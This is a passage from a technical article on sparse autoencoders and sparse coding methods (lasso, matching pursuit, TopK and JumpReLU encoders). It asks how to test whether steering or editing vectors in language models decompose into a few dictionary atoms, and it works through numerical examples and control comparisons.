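where a larger λ gives a sparser code and a larger error. The guarantee for noisy vectors is weaker. It covers at most (1 + 1/μ)/4 atoms, which is 13 for the dictionary above even at the lowest possible coherence. It also promises only that the code will be close to the true one.

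The lasso makes its coefficients too small. When the atoms are perpendicular, each coefficient is the inner product of v with the atom, moved towards zero by λ, or zero if that move would change its sign. For v = (3, 1, 0.2) and λ = 0.5, the result is (2.5, 0.5, 0). The support is sensible, but the largest coefficient has shrunk by a sixth and the second by half, which changes both the length and the direction of the reconstruction. The error is 23% of the length of v, compared with 6% if one keeps the same two atoms without shrinking their coefficients. Researchers can avoid most of this shrinkage by using the lasso only to choose the support and then refitting the coefficients by least squares.

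After refitting, the number of non-zero coefficients still depends on the length of v. With λ still at 0.5, tripling v gives three non-zero coefficients and dividing it by ten gives none. The original and rescaled vectors all point in the same direction, and their exact L0 norms are equal. Comparing the lasso codes of editing vectors that differ in length therefore requires rescaling either λ or the vectors.

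The ReLU encoder of an SAE has the same form as the first pass of one lasso solver. The solver starts from an all-zero code. Each pass takes the inner product of every atom with the part of v that the code does not yet reconstruct, adds these products to the code and shrinks the result by λ. If the coefficients cannot be negative, the first pass gives ReLU(Dᵀv − λ), which is an SAE encoder whose weights are the atoms and whose bias is −λ. The SAE stops after this pass, while the solver's later passes correct for overlaps between atoms.

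### Greedy and gradient pursuit

Greedy methods build the support one atom at a time. Tropp analyses orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP), which works as follows.

1. Start with an empty support and set the residual r equal to v.
2. Add the atom whose inner product with r is largest in absolute value.
3. Refit all the coefficients on the support by least squares, and set r to what they fail to reconstruct.
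4. Return to step 2 until r is short enough or the support has k atoms.

Plain matching pursuit computes a coefficient only for the new atom and doesn't refit the earlier ones, so the earlier coefficients are no longer the best fit when atoms overlap. Finding 20 atoms among 16,384 in 2,304 dimensions takes about 750 million multiplications for the inner products, which is little work for a modern computer.

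Both the coherence limit and Tropp's condition on the support also guarantee that OMP recovers an exactly sparse code. For vectors that are only approximately sparse, Tropp bounds the error of OMP after k steps by √(1 + 6k) times the smallest error possible with k atoms. For ten atoms this factor is about 7.8, so if the best ten leave an error of 5%, the bound guarantees only that OMP's error is at most about 39%. The bound also requires that the absolute cosines between any atom and any k others add up to at most a third, so it does not hold for any k if two atoms have a cosine of 0.82.

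OMP can recover the correct support under noise only if every coefficient is large enough relative to the error. Bruckstein and colleagues quote a result that subtracts ε/(μc) from the usual limit, where c is the smallest coefficient in absolute value and v has length one. If v combines nearly perpendicular atoms in equal amounts, and the dictionary has the lowest coherence possible with 16,384 atoms, the result covers up to about ten atoms at ε = 0.1 and about four at ε = 0.2.

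In practice, both OMP and basis pursuit do much better than this. Bruckstein and colleagues filled a dictionary of 200 atoms in 100 dimensions with random numbers. Its coherence was 0.424, which guarantees recovery only for codes with one atom. They built vectors from known random codes, a hundred for each number of atoms, and ran both methods on them. Both recovered codes of up to 26 atoms. With noise a tenth as long as the vector, both stayed close to the true code for up to 15 atoms. Without noise, OMP did slightly better than basis pursuit, but this advantage disappears if the coefficients are all 1 or −1.

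For large random dictionaries, basis pursuit almost always succeeds up to a sharp threshold and almost always fails beyond it. When m is much larger than d, the threshold is about d/(2 log(m/d)) atoms. For d = 2,304 and m = 16,384, the formula gives roughly 590, compared with 26 from the best possible coherence. But learned dictionaries are not random. In a random dictionary of this size, a cosine of 0.82 would be 39 standard deviations from zero. How well a method works on a given SAE's dictionary has to be measured, which one can do by building vectors from known codes over that dictionary and trying to recover the codes.

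Using such a method in place of an SAE's encoder is called inference-time optimisation. Lewis Smith discusses it in his part of Conmy and Nanda's *[Full Post] Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, a collection of research notes from Google DeepMind. OMP is poorly suited to the processors that run neural networks, because exact least squares involves many sequential steps. Smith therefore uses gradient pursuit, an existing algorithm that replaces the refitting with a single gradient step. The gradient consists of the inner products between the chosen atoms and the residual. The method has already computed these to choose the next atom, so the step takes little extra computation. A simple formula gives the best step length.

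Smith's version of gradient pursuit makes two changes to keep the coefficients non-negative, like an SAE's. It picks the atom with the largest positive inner product, ignoring negative ones however large, and it sets negative coefficients to zero after each step. It can also pick the same atom more than once, so n steps sometimes produce fewer than n atoms.

Smith compared the resulting coefficients for one latent with those from the SAE's own encoder, at about 40 active latents per activation. The two methods agreed well when the latent was strongly active and hardly at all when it was weakly active. SAE encoders often produce many small coefficients that raise the L0 norm but contribute little to the reconstruction, whereas gradient pursuit tends to give an atom either a substantial coefficient or none. Two codes with an L0 norm of 40 can therefore have different numbers of substantial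 coefficients, depending on the method used to compute them.

### Controlling L0 inside the encoder

Some SAEs control the number of active latents more directly than an L1 penalty does. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) describe the main variants in *Sparse but Wrong*. The variants differ in how they treat the numbers the encoder computes before its non-linearity, such as (3, 1, 0.2) for one input and (0.6, 0.4, 0.1) for another.

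TopK, which keeps the k largest numbers, gives the codes (3, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0, 0) when k = 1. BatchTopK keeps the largest numbers across a whole batch, with an average of k per input. In this example it keeps 3 and 1, so the first input has two active latents and the second has none. This also makes fractional targets possible, such as an average of 1.8. JumpReLU keeps every number above a threshold τ and replaces the rest with zero:

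JumpReLU(x) = x if x > τ, and 0 otherwise

With τ = 0.5, JumpReLU gives the codes (3, 1, 0) and (0.6, 0, 0). An ordinary ReLU with a bias of −0.5 keeps the same entries nonzero but shrinks each by 0.5, giving (2.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.1, 0, 0). The L0 norm of JumpReLU's codes depends on the threshold, which training adjusts through a sparsity term in the loss, whereas in TopK and BatchTopK the target number of active latents is a setting. After training, BatchTopK SAEs switch to JumpReLU with one threshold for all latents.

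None of these rules searches for the sparsest code. A TopK encoder normally returns k atoms whether the vector needs one or a thousand, so only the reconstruction error is informative. A JumpReLU encoder returns a varying number of atoms, but that number depends on the vector's scale. Dividing the first example by ten puts every entry below the threshold, so the code is empty.

All three also choose their atoms in a single pass, so two similar atoms can both become active because of the same component of the input. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, note that a single pass is guaranteed to select the correct atoms only if the dictionary's coherence is small. They built an SAE whose encoder runs matching pursuit, subtracting each chosen atom's contribution before it chooses the next. On images of handwritten digits, it reconstructed the input better than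 four one-pass designs at every sparsity level they tried. The atoms in its dictionary were more similar to one another than those in the other designs, but the atoms it selected for any one image were less similar.

### Five atoms that mislead the substitutes

A small example shows how these methods can go wrong. In a four-dimensional space, the atoms are the coordinate directions e₁ to e₄, which stand for French, formality, business and letters respectively, and the unit vector u = (0.7, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1), which stands for formal French business letters. The editing vector is v = e₁ + e₂, formal French. Reproducing u takes all four of the other atoms, so the spark is 5, and the two-atom code for v must be the only sparsest one. Its L1 norm is 2.

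Every exact code for v uses some amount t of u and corrects for it with the other atoms:

v = t·u + (1 − 0.7t)(e₁ + e₂) − 0.1t(e₃ + e₄)

Adding one unit of u reduces the coefficients of e₁ and e₂ by a total of 1.4. It also adds 1 to the L1 norm for u itself and 0.2 for removing the unwanted business and letters. The L1 norm is therefore 2 − 0.2t until the coefficients of e₁ and e₂ reach zero at t = 10/7, where the norm is 12/7, or about 1.71. For larger t, those coefficients become negative and the norm rises again. Basis pursuit therefore represents formal French as a formal French business letter minus some business and some letters.

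OMP ends up with the same code. The inner product of v with u is 1.4, compared with 1 for e₁ and e₂, so OMP starts with u. The residual is then (0.02, 0.02, −0.14, −0.14). OMP selects e₃ and e₄ next, and the error is zero after the final refitting.

| Method | u | e₁ | e₂ | e₃ | e₄ | L0 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest L0 norm | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Smallest L2 norm | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.51 | −0.07 | −0.07 | 5 | 1.86 |
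| Basis pursuit | 1.43 | 0 | 0 | −0.14 | −0.14 | 3 | 1.71 |
| OMP, until the error is zero | 1.43 | 0 | 0 | −0.14 | −0.14 | 3 | 1.71 |
| Basis pursuit, no negative coefficients | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

A TopK encoder with k = 2 that uses the atoms as its weights does worse than any of them. It selects u and either e₁ or e₂, with coefficients of 1.4 and 1, and so counts part of v twice. The error is 71% of the length of v, although two atoms can reproduce v exactly. A trained encoder could have other weights, but it would still select atoms in one pass.

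Tropp's condition is not met here. The closest combination of e₁ and e₂ to u has coefficients of 0.7 and 0.7, which add up to 1.4, and the condition requires a sum below 1. The condition is sufficient for basis pursuit to succeed, but not always necessary. If u were (0.678, 0.678, 0.2, 0.2), the sum would still be 1.36, but correcting for business and letters would now add more to the L1 norm than using u removes. Basis pursuit would therefore return e₁ + e₂, while OMP would still start with u and finish with three atoms.

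If negative coefficients are forbidden, an exact code cannot use the original u, because no combination with positive coefficients can remove the business and letters that u brings in. The only exact code left is e₁ + e₂, which basis pursuit finds. A non-negative version of OMP starts with u, adds e₁ and e₂, and gives u a coefficient of zero when it refits.

This depends on exact reconstruction as well as on the sign rule. The non-negative lasso uses u again as soon as λ is above zero. At λ = 0.02, the coefficients are 0.4 for u and 0.7 each for e₁ and e₂. From λ = 0.07, u is the only atom with a nonzero coefficient, until λ is large enough to make every coefficient zero. Three steps of non-negative gradient pursuit give u a coefficient of 1.36 and e₁ and e₂ coefficients below 0.1, because single gradient steps correct the first choice only slowly.

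With a tolerance of 15% or more, even minimising L0 selects u, because u alone reconstructs v with an error of 14% and so gives an acceptable code with one atom. The number of atoms varies only from one to three across these codes, but the supports {e₁, e₂} and {u, e₃, e₄} share no atoms. Minimising a substitute for L0 can therefore give a usable estimate of k but select the wrong concepts.

But some editing vectors need both positive and negative coefficients. In this example, the vector e₁ − e₂, which makes French less formal, has no exact non-negative code. Allowing negative coefficients makes it possible to represent such vectors, but it also allows the code with u, −e₃ and −e₄ again.

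## Which dictionary, and how the chosen sparsity decides it

The number of atoms in a code depends on the dictionary, which researchers have to learn from activations. Before training, they choose how many atoms the dictionary has and how many of them the code for each activation may contain, and both choices change the learned atoms.

### When sparse data determine their dictionary

Suppose every activation is an exact combination of k atoms from an unknown dictionary. With k = 1, each activation lies along one atom, so the data form lines through the origin that give the atoms' directions. With k = 2 in a four-dimensional space, each pair of atoms spans a plane. Two planes in four dimensions normally meet only at the origin, so a line that several of them share must be the direction of an atom. The toy layer has too few dimensions for this. Combinations of two of its three atoms fill the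 whole plane, so the atoms can't be identified from the activations.

Hillar and Sommer turned this reasoning into a theorem in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011). The theorem requires every activation to be an exact combination of at most k atoms. No two codes that use at most k atoms may give the same activation, which means that the spark of the dictionary exceeds 2k. The data must also include k + 1 randomly drawn activations for every possible set of k atoms. Then, with probability 1, any dictionary of the same size that can also express every activation with at most k atoms has the same atoms, apart from their order and scale.

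The condition on the data is very hard to meet. With 16 atoms and k = 3, there are 560 possible sets of three atoms, so 2,240 activations are enough. With 16,384 atoms and k = 20, the theorem's number rises to about 2 × 10⁶⁷. This number is sufficient but not necessary, so fewer may be enough in practice. However, real text never combines its concepts in every possible way, and SAEs never reconstruct activations exactly.

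Hillar and Sommer take the number of atoms and k as given, while *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) lets both vary. It assumes a true dictionary in which at most K atoms are active at once, data that cover every combination of K atoms, and a condition that keeps small sets of atoms far from linear dependence. No other dictionary that meets this last condition and reproduces every activation exactly can have shorter codes. If such a dictionary has fewer atoms than the true one, some of its codes must have at least 2K active atoms. With K = 20, for example, a dictionary with one atom fewer would need at least 40 active atoms for some activations.

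Peng and colleagues state that the theorem does not show that a true dictionary exists. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) also covers the case where the number of features is unknown, and identifies the smallest set that fits the data. According to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), it is poorly understood whether the dictionaries that SAEs learn meet such conditions.

### Correlated concepts and missing atoms

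If two concepts always occur together, no amount of data can separate their directions. A one-sided dependence is enough to leave one direction undetermined. Suppose every text about poodles is also about dogs, and its activation is the sum of a dog atom and a poodle atom. Peng and colleagues point out that subtracting any multiple of the dog atom from the poodle atom, and raising the dog coefficient to compensate whenever the poodle atom is active, leaves the activations and the L0 norms of their codes unchanged. The data then determine which texts activate the poodle latent, but not the direction of its atom.

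Minimising L0 can even select the wrong dictionary. If the dog and poodle atoms always have equal strength in poodle texts, replacing the poodle atom with a "dog plus poodle" atom shortens the codes for those texts from two atoms to one. The dog latent then does not activate on poodles, which the literature calls absorption. But the editing vector that turns other dogs into poodles is the original poodle atom, and the new dictionary needs two atoms to express it, "dog plus poodle" minus "dog". A dictionary with shorter codes for activations can therefore have longer codes for editing vectors.

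A dictionary with too few atoms has to leave some concepts out. Peng and colleagues prove that it can still recover the most common ones if its sparsity matches that of the true dictionary and no concept nearly always accompanies another. The guarantee covers a concept if its frequency exceeds, by a constant factor, the total frequency of the concepts that don't fit. The number of concepts covered grows slowly with the size of the dictionary: if the i-th most common concept has a frequency proportional to 1/i², quadrupling the dictionary only doubles it. In their simulations, dictionaries recovered many more concepts than the guarantee covers.

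The result was less clean when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 25 latents on data made from 50 correlated features. Even at the best sparsity setting, the 25 atoms contained components of the features that had no atom of their own.

### What a wrong L0 does to the atoms

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed, in experiments where they knew the true features, that an SAE with the wrong average L0 learns atoms that don't match those features. Most researchers have treated the choice of L0 as a trade-off between simple codes and accurate reconstruction.

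Their smaller experiment used five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions. Each was present in 40% of inputs, so the true L0 was 2. The first feature had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which were uncorrelated with one another. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five directions. They then started a second SAE from the correct dictionary and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. The atoms for the other four features each drifted towards the first feature, but not towards one another. When the correlation was −0.4, these atoms picked up a negative component of the first feature instead, and when it was zero, they did not mix. The mixing grew as L0 fell, and below 1.7 the atoms hardly resembled the features.

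The larger experiment had 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations and a true L0 of 11. Training with an L0 of 11 recovered the features exactly. With an L0 of 18, many atoms were correct and others were mixtures of features. With an L0 of 5, every atom was a mixture, and the atoms for common features were the worst. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then limited the correct dictionary to five active latents as well and compared it with the one trained with an L0 of 5, using 100,000 samples. The mean squared error was 4.88 for the correct dictionary and 2.73 for the incorrect one.

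Raising L0 during training did not fully correct the wrong atoms learned when it was too low. An SAE whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 kept many wrong atoms, while one whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 ended with the right ones.

When only one latent may be active, the wrong dictionary can have a lower reconstruction error than the right one. Suppose two perpendicular features, f₁ and f₂, have strength 1 whenever they occur, and f₁ occurs alone in 40% of inputs and together with f₂ in another 40%. An atom along f₁ reconstructs the first group exactly but misses f₂ in the second, which gives a squared error of 1 there and an average of 0.4 over all inputs. An atom along 0.6f₁ + 0.4f₂ has an error of 0.31 on the first group and 0.08 on the second, for an average of 0.15.

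Chanin and Garriga-Alonso extend this to any number of perpendicular features. If some inputs have more active features than the SAE is allowed to use, the correct dictionary isn't a local minimum of the error. Adding a small amount δ of an omitted feature to an active atom lowers the error in proportion to δ on the inputs that contain both. It raises the error on all other inputs only in proportion to δ², so the total error falls when δ is small. Gradient descent therefore moves away from the correct dictionary even when it starts there.

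The theorem only partly explains the experiments. Its proof covers an SAE without biases, for which mixing in a *positive* amount of the omitted feature always helps, whatever the correlation. The trained SAEs, however, mixed in negative amounts for negatively correlated features and nothing for uncorrelated ones. This is probably because they had biases, which can supply the average amount of an omitted feature, so the atoms only have to account for deviations from that average.

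Researchers usually compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against L0 and preferring the lower curve. When L0 is below its true value, this method leads them to reject the correct dictionary. So a dictionary with lower L0 at equal error, or lower error at equal L0, is not necessarily closer to the correct one.

An SAE with too low an L0 can increase or decrease the number of atoms an editing vector needs. Suppose French texts in the training data tend to be formal, and the SAE has learned an atom along French + 0.3 × formality. A clean French vector then needs a second atom to remove the formality, or else has an error of 29%. But a vector from carelessly chosen prompts that contains the same mixture needs only one atom, while it would need two in the correct dictionary. A small k may therefore result from the dictionary and the editing vector mixing the same concepts.

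### Looking for the right L0 in a language model

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model's activations. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose estimating it from the average absolute cosine between pairs of atoms. If two atoms that should be perpendicular both contain 0.3 of the same third feature, their cosine becomes 0.09, so widespread mixing of features raises the average. In the experiment with 50 features, the average was lowest at the true L0 of 11.

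They trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2b, the model in which Mayne and colleagues studied editing vectors. At layer 5, the average cosine rose sharply at low L0 and was nearly flat over a long range above about 200. They also tested how well classifiers using only a few latents could detect labelled properties of text, across more than 100 tasks, and performance peaked at an L0 of about 200. At layer 12, the average cosine was lowest at an L0 of about 200 for BatchTopK and 250 to 300 for JumpReLU. Most openly available SAEs have an L0 below 100. The SAE that Mayne and colleagues used has an L0 of 173, but it is not clearly too sparse, because it has half as many latents as the SAEs tested here and narrower SAEs should have a lower L0.

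Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that this evidence rules out low L0 values better than it identifies the right one. At an L0 of 750, they also saw signs that some latents were active too rarely and others too often, so one value may not suit every latent. A low average cosine proves little by itself, because random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions average about 0.017 and correspond to no concepts, so the measure is useful only for comparing dictionaries trained on the same activations.

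Two years earlier, in Conmy and Nanda's 2024 collection, Lewis Smith had used gradient pursuit to show an advantage for training SAEs less sparsely. He took the dictionaries of several SAEs trained on a one-layer language model with different L1 penalties, kept each dictionary fixed, and varied the number of atoms per activation. He measured how well the model predicted text when the reconstruction replaced the activation. The dictionary from an SAE with an L0 of 99 did best. Even when he allowed far fewer atoms, it beat dictionaries trained at that lower L0. A random dictionary of the same size did very poorly. Smith reports similar results for larger models.

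Both results favour training at a higher L0 than one wants in the final codes, but they conflict at low L0. In the experiment with 50 features, the dictionary trained at an L0 of 5 reconstructed better at 5 than the correct dictionary did, whereas Smith's sparsely trained dictionaries did worse at low L0. Smith measured prediction instead of squared error, used L1 penalties and found codes by a different method, any of which might account for the difference. His comparison with random atoms is easier to interpret. It shows that training finds structure that a large set of arbitrary directions lacks, though many different dictionaries could share that advantage.

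### Different seeds, different atoms

Training can also produce different dictionaries from the same data and settings, because an SAE's loss has many local minima. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared SAEs that differed only in the random seed that set their initial weights. They paired the latents one to one and called a latent shared if its encoder weights and its atom each had a cosine of at least 0.7 with its partner's. Two SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on the small language model Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,072 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the others.

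Sharing became rarer with more latents and with a larger k, and more common with longer training. SAEs with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK ones. These effects help explain why earlier work was more optimistic. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), for example, reported that its training was robust to a change of seed. Paulo and Belrose note that the earlier figures of over 90% came from smaller SAEs with ReLU encoders. The effect of k is harder to reconcile with the idea that typical SAEs are too sparse, because raising k towards its true value should make the atoms better determined.

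Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, replied with a study of 96 TopK SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and k = 64. They required only the atoms to match, again with a cosine of 0.7. On average, an atom reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs, but most atoms reappeared almost always or almost never. Removing stable atoms damaged reconstruction and next-word prediction far more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio chosen because unstable atoms are active less often. The unstable atoms tended to respond to surface details such as punctuation and fragments of words.

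Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable atoms of different SAEs occupy much the same subspace, which suggests that each SAE picks a different set of directions within it. An editing vector in that subspace could have a similar error in every SAE but a different support in each. However, the subspace's effective dimension is around 60% of the layer's, and even a random subspace of that size would contain about 60% of the squared length of a typical vector.

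A cosine of 0.7 is a loose standard for editing vectors. Replacing an atom with one whose cosine to it is only 0.7 leaves an error of 71%, so two dictionaries can give quite different expansions of the same vector even when all their atoms match by this standard.

### Whether atoms split further

If a dictionary contained the basic units of a network's representation, its atoms should not break into simpler ones. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested this by training a second SAE, or meta-SAE, on the atoms of a first. The first SAE had 49,152 atoms and was trained on GPT-2 Small's activations. The meta-SAE had 2,304 atoms and used about four of them to reconstruct each atom of the first. For instance, the atom for Albert Einstein broke down into science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words beginning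 with E.

The decompositions were useful as descriptions: a language model given only the descriptions of the parts picked the right atom from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance of the atoms, which in terms of the sparse expansion hypothesis is k = 4 with ε around 0.67. Four atoms from a random dictionary of the same size would explain roughly 6% of a random direction in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, so the atoms have a good deal of shared sparse structure.

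Larger dictionaries add new information as well as recombining the atoms of smaller ones. Leask and colleagues moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones and found that some improved the reconstruction because they carried information the smaller SAE had missed. Others duplicated information the smaller SAE already had and were useful only as replacements. Some of these resembled several of the smaller SAE's atoms at once, like the blue-square atom that combines a colour and a shape. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size gives a complete set of indivisible atoms, and advise choosing the size to suit the task.

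Peng and colleagues dispute the pessimistic reading. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 atoms on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the atoms in the 4,096-atom SAEs had a match in all five larger sizes, at a cosine threshold of 0.7. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their atoms. Principal components from the same collections matched at most 15% of the time, and typically about 1%, so similarity between the collections does not explain the overlap.

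Peng and colleagues also found that some splitting reverses. A latent for the initial letter "a" became less reliable as the SAEs grew and narrower latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" took over some of its cases, but it recovered in the largest SAEs. The dip disappeared when they gave the smaller SAEs as many active latents as the largest, so too low an L0 probably caused the splitting in this case. They tested only embeddings, so it remains open whether the same holds for the activations inside a language model.

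The two groups disagree about which dictionary contains the parts. Leask and colleagues expand the atoms of a large SAE over a smaller set. Peng and colleagues instead describe an atom in a small SAE as a "molecule" of atoms from the largest one. Their example is an atom that responds to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers film franchise, which have separate latents in the largest SAE. Linear algebra permits both descriptions, because if c = a + b then a = c − b. A short expansion of one dictionary's atoms over the other's therefore does not show which atoms are basic.

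### A thousand animals and fifty attributes

The earlier example of a thousand animals in a fifty-dimensional subspace shows how optimizing for sparsity can produce a dictionary that the network does not use. Suppose the fifty attributes have perpendicular directions, each animal is the sum of ten of them, and later layers read only the attributes. If each activation represents one animal, a dictionary of attributes needs ten atoms for it and a dictionary of animals needs one. The L1 norm is also lower with the animal dictionary, at √10, or about 3.2, compared with 10 for the attributes. An SAE with 1,000 atoms available for this subspace would therefore tend to learn the animals, while one with only 50 could reconstruct every animal exactly by learning the attributes.

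Hillar and Sommer's theorem does not help to choose between the two dictionaries. With k = 1, it guarantees that the animals are the only dictionary of 1,000 atoms that fits, since no two of them are parallel and the data include each one. It gives no such guarantee for the attributes, because the data contain only a thousand of the roughly ten billion ways to choose ten attributes from fifty. The animal dictionary is identifiable and optimally sparse, even though no later layer reads its atoms.

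For editing vectors, which dictionary gives the sparser code depends on the edit. If furry animals otherwise have the same mix of attributes as the rest, the difference between the two groups' mean vectors is a multiple of a single attribute atom. Over the animal dictionary, the difference between their mean codes has a non-zero coefficient for all thousand animals, and even the sparsest exact code can need up to fifty atoms. The vector that turns an elephant into a rabbit takes two animal atoms, but about sixteen attribute atoms if the two animals share two attributes. A test would therefore favour the attribute dictionary if its edits changed attributes, and the animal dictionary if they turned one animal into another.

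New inputs can distinguish the two dictionaries even when the original data cannot. An invented animal with an unfamiliar set of ten attributes can still be written with ten atoms from the attribute dictionary, while the animal dictionary has no atom for it and may need many. But this would only show how the network composes its activations. Finding out which directions the later layers use requires changing the activations and observing the effect on the output.

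## What would count as a test

The claim that some dictionary works for every editing vector can fail only if the number of atoms m is limited, because a large enough dictionary gives any vector a short code. Jeong and Kim (2009), in *Sparse Linear Representation*, show that for large dimension d and a well-chosen dictionary of exponential size, k atoms can bring the squared error down to about m^(−2k/d) of the vector's squared length. In a layer with 2,304 dimensions, 20 atoms would then reach a cosine of 0.9 with any vector if the dictionary had around 10⁴¹ atoms, far more than anyone will train.

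### Claims that can fail

If the dictionary size m is limited, a family of more than m editing vectors can test the hypothesis, because the dictionary can't include each vector as its own entry. N vectors of dimension d contain Nd numbers, while the dictionary and codes with k coefficients per vector have about md + Nk. Arbitrary vectors will not fit exactly once N exceeds md/(d − k), which is only slightly more than m when k is far below d.

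A family only slightly larger than m gives a weak test. If N is 1.1m, copying m of the vectors into the dictionary gives k = 1 for 91% of the family. A convincing test of this kind with 16,384 atoms would need many more concepts than atoms, but Mayne and colleagues had seven concepts. Hiramatsu and colleagues get far more vectors than atoms by taking a separate difference for each pair of activations and learning a small dictionary from these differences. But each experiment takes all its differences from a single contrast, such as unsafe against safe answers, so it tests whether that contrast has a few parts, not whether many concepts share a dictionary.

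If the dictionary is fixed in advance, a small family of editing vectors is enough for a test. An SAE trained on general text before anyone computes the editing vectors cannot have been fitted to them, so even one vector can count against the hypothesis. If the dictionary is learned from editing vectors, the test must use concepts that were absent from its training. New texts about the same concepts are not enough, and near-synonyms must also be excluded, because a dictionary that has learned "polite" will need only one atom for "courteous".

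A good result over one dictionary supports the claim that a suitable dictionary exists, but a bad result rules out only that dictionary, because one with a different size or random seed might do better. Only failures over many dictionaries of the stated size would make the broader claim implausible.

### Tracing error against the number of atoms

A test of a fixed dictionary could run as follows.

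1. Fix D, the layer and the recipe for the editing vectors. State in advance which k and ε would count as success.
2. Choose whether coefficients may be negative, and apply the same rule in every comparison. Differences of means usually need both signs.
3. For each editing vector, find the best code with 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and more atoms, and record the error each time.
4. Repeat this with random vectors and with other dictionaries.
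5. Add the rebuilt vectors to the network's activations and compare their effects with those of the originals.

An SAE's own encoder is a poor choice for step 3. Mayne and colleagues gave one the zero vector, which should be encoded as all zeros, but its most active latent had a value of 89. The same latent was the most active for the corrigibility vector, at 95, so most of that vector's code came from the encoder's biases. Rescaling the vector did not solve the problem, because the biases offset components that all activations share, and these cancel when one activation is subtracted from another. A quick way to check a solver before using it is to run it on the zero vector.

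*Line of Sight* avoids the encoder by giving each atom a random on/off switch and using gradient descent to adjust the coefficients and the switches' probabilities together. The objective combines the cosine with the expected number of atoms switched on. Varying the weight on the expected number gives a curve of fit against k.

A test should report the curves for each vector separately, since an average over vectors that need 5 atoms and vectors that need 500 describes neither group. The curves also need a noise floor. Suppose a researcher computes the same editing vector from each half of the prompts, and the two results have a cosine of 0.8. If the noise in the two halves is independent and equally strong, it makes up a ninth of the squared length of their average, so the noise is a third as long as the average. A code with a relative error well below a third would have to be fitting the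 noise.

### The fit to expect by chance

Even a random vector has some overlap with its best 20 atoms. To estimate how much, take a random vector v of length one and m random atoms. The inner product of v with each atom is approximately normal, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. The probability that a normal variable exceeds t standard deviations falls roughly as e^(−t²/2), so the i-th largest squared inner product is about 2 ln(m/i)/d. If the chosen atoms are nearly perpendicular, the share of squared length they explain is the sum of the k largest:

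(2/d) × [ln(m/1) + ln(m/2) + … + ln(m/k)] ≈ 2k ln(em/k) / d

With d = 2,304, m = 16,384 and k = 20, this estimate is about 13%, which means that 20 atoms give a cosine of 0.37 and an error of 93% by chance alone. Forbidding negative coefficients lowers the estimate to about 12%, as would halving the dictionary size m.

The estimate is rough because the formula overstates the largest inner products. A more careful calculation gives about 10% for the 20 atoms that individually fit best. An exhaustive search over sets of 20 atoms would do better because it could account for overlaps between atoms. Jeong and Kim also prove a limit, which they credit to earlier work, on how well any dictionary can fit random vectors when d is large. At these sizes, the limit is about 17% for 20 atoms, and a typical random vector needs at least 250 atoms to reach a cosine of 0.9. An editing vector that reached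 0.9 with 20 atoms would be fitted far better than expected by chance.

This comparison is too easy for editing vectors to pass, because it assumes that v is equally likely to point in any direction. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and both editing vectors and learned atoms tend to lie along the directions of high variance. Suppose the vectors and atoms all lay in a 200-dimensional subspace of the 2,304 dimensions. The 20 best-fitting atoms would then explain more than half of a random vector in that subspace, and the theoretical limit would rise to 87%. Editing vectors could therefore easily beat uniformly random vectors without being made of a few concepts.

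A fairer control has the same covariance as the activations, so its coordinates have the same variances and correlations. Lee and Heimersheim (2024) construct one in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* by drawing two random vectors from a normal distribution with the activations' mean and covariance and subtracting one from the other. This suits editing vectors well, since they are also differences. The control keeps the activations' uneven spread but has no sparse structure beyond it.

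Lee and Heimersheim also use differences between two real activations. If activations are sparse over D, these differences will also be fairly sparse, so comparing concept directions with them is a different test. It shows whether averaging over a concept gives shorter codes than subtracting two arbitrary activations.

The dictionary needs controls as well. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) trains SAEs whose atoms stay fixed at random directions, drawn either uniformly or with the activations' covariance. The layer's coordinate axes, loosely its neurons, are another obvious control. There are only d of them, so the chance level is lower, about 8% for 20 axes in 2,304 dimensions. If a few axes account for most of an editing vector's length, the vector has a short code even without a learned dictionary.

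| Control | What it means if the control does equally well |
|---|---|
| Uniformly random vectors | The number of atoms explains the fit |
| Random vectors with the activations' covariance | The fit reflects only where activations vary most |
| Differences between two real activations | Editing vectors are no sparser than other differences |
| Uniformly random atoms | Training the dictionary added nothing |
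| Random atoms with the activations' covariance | Training captured little beyond the covariance |
| Coordinate axes | The vector is sparse without any learned atoms |

### Comparing the effects on the output

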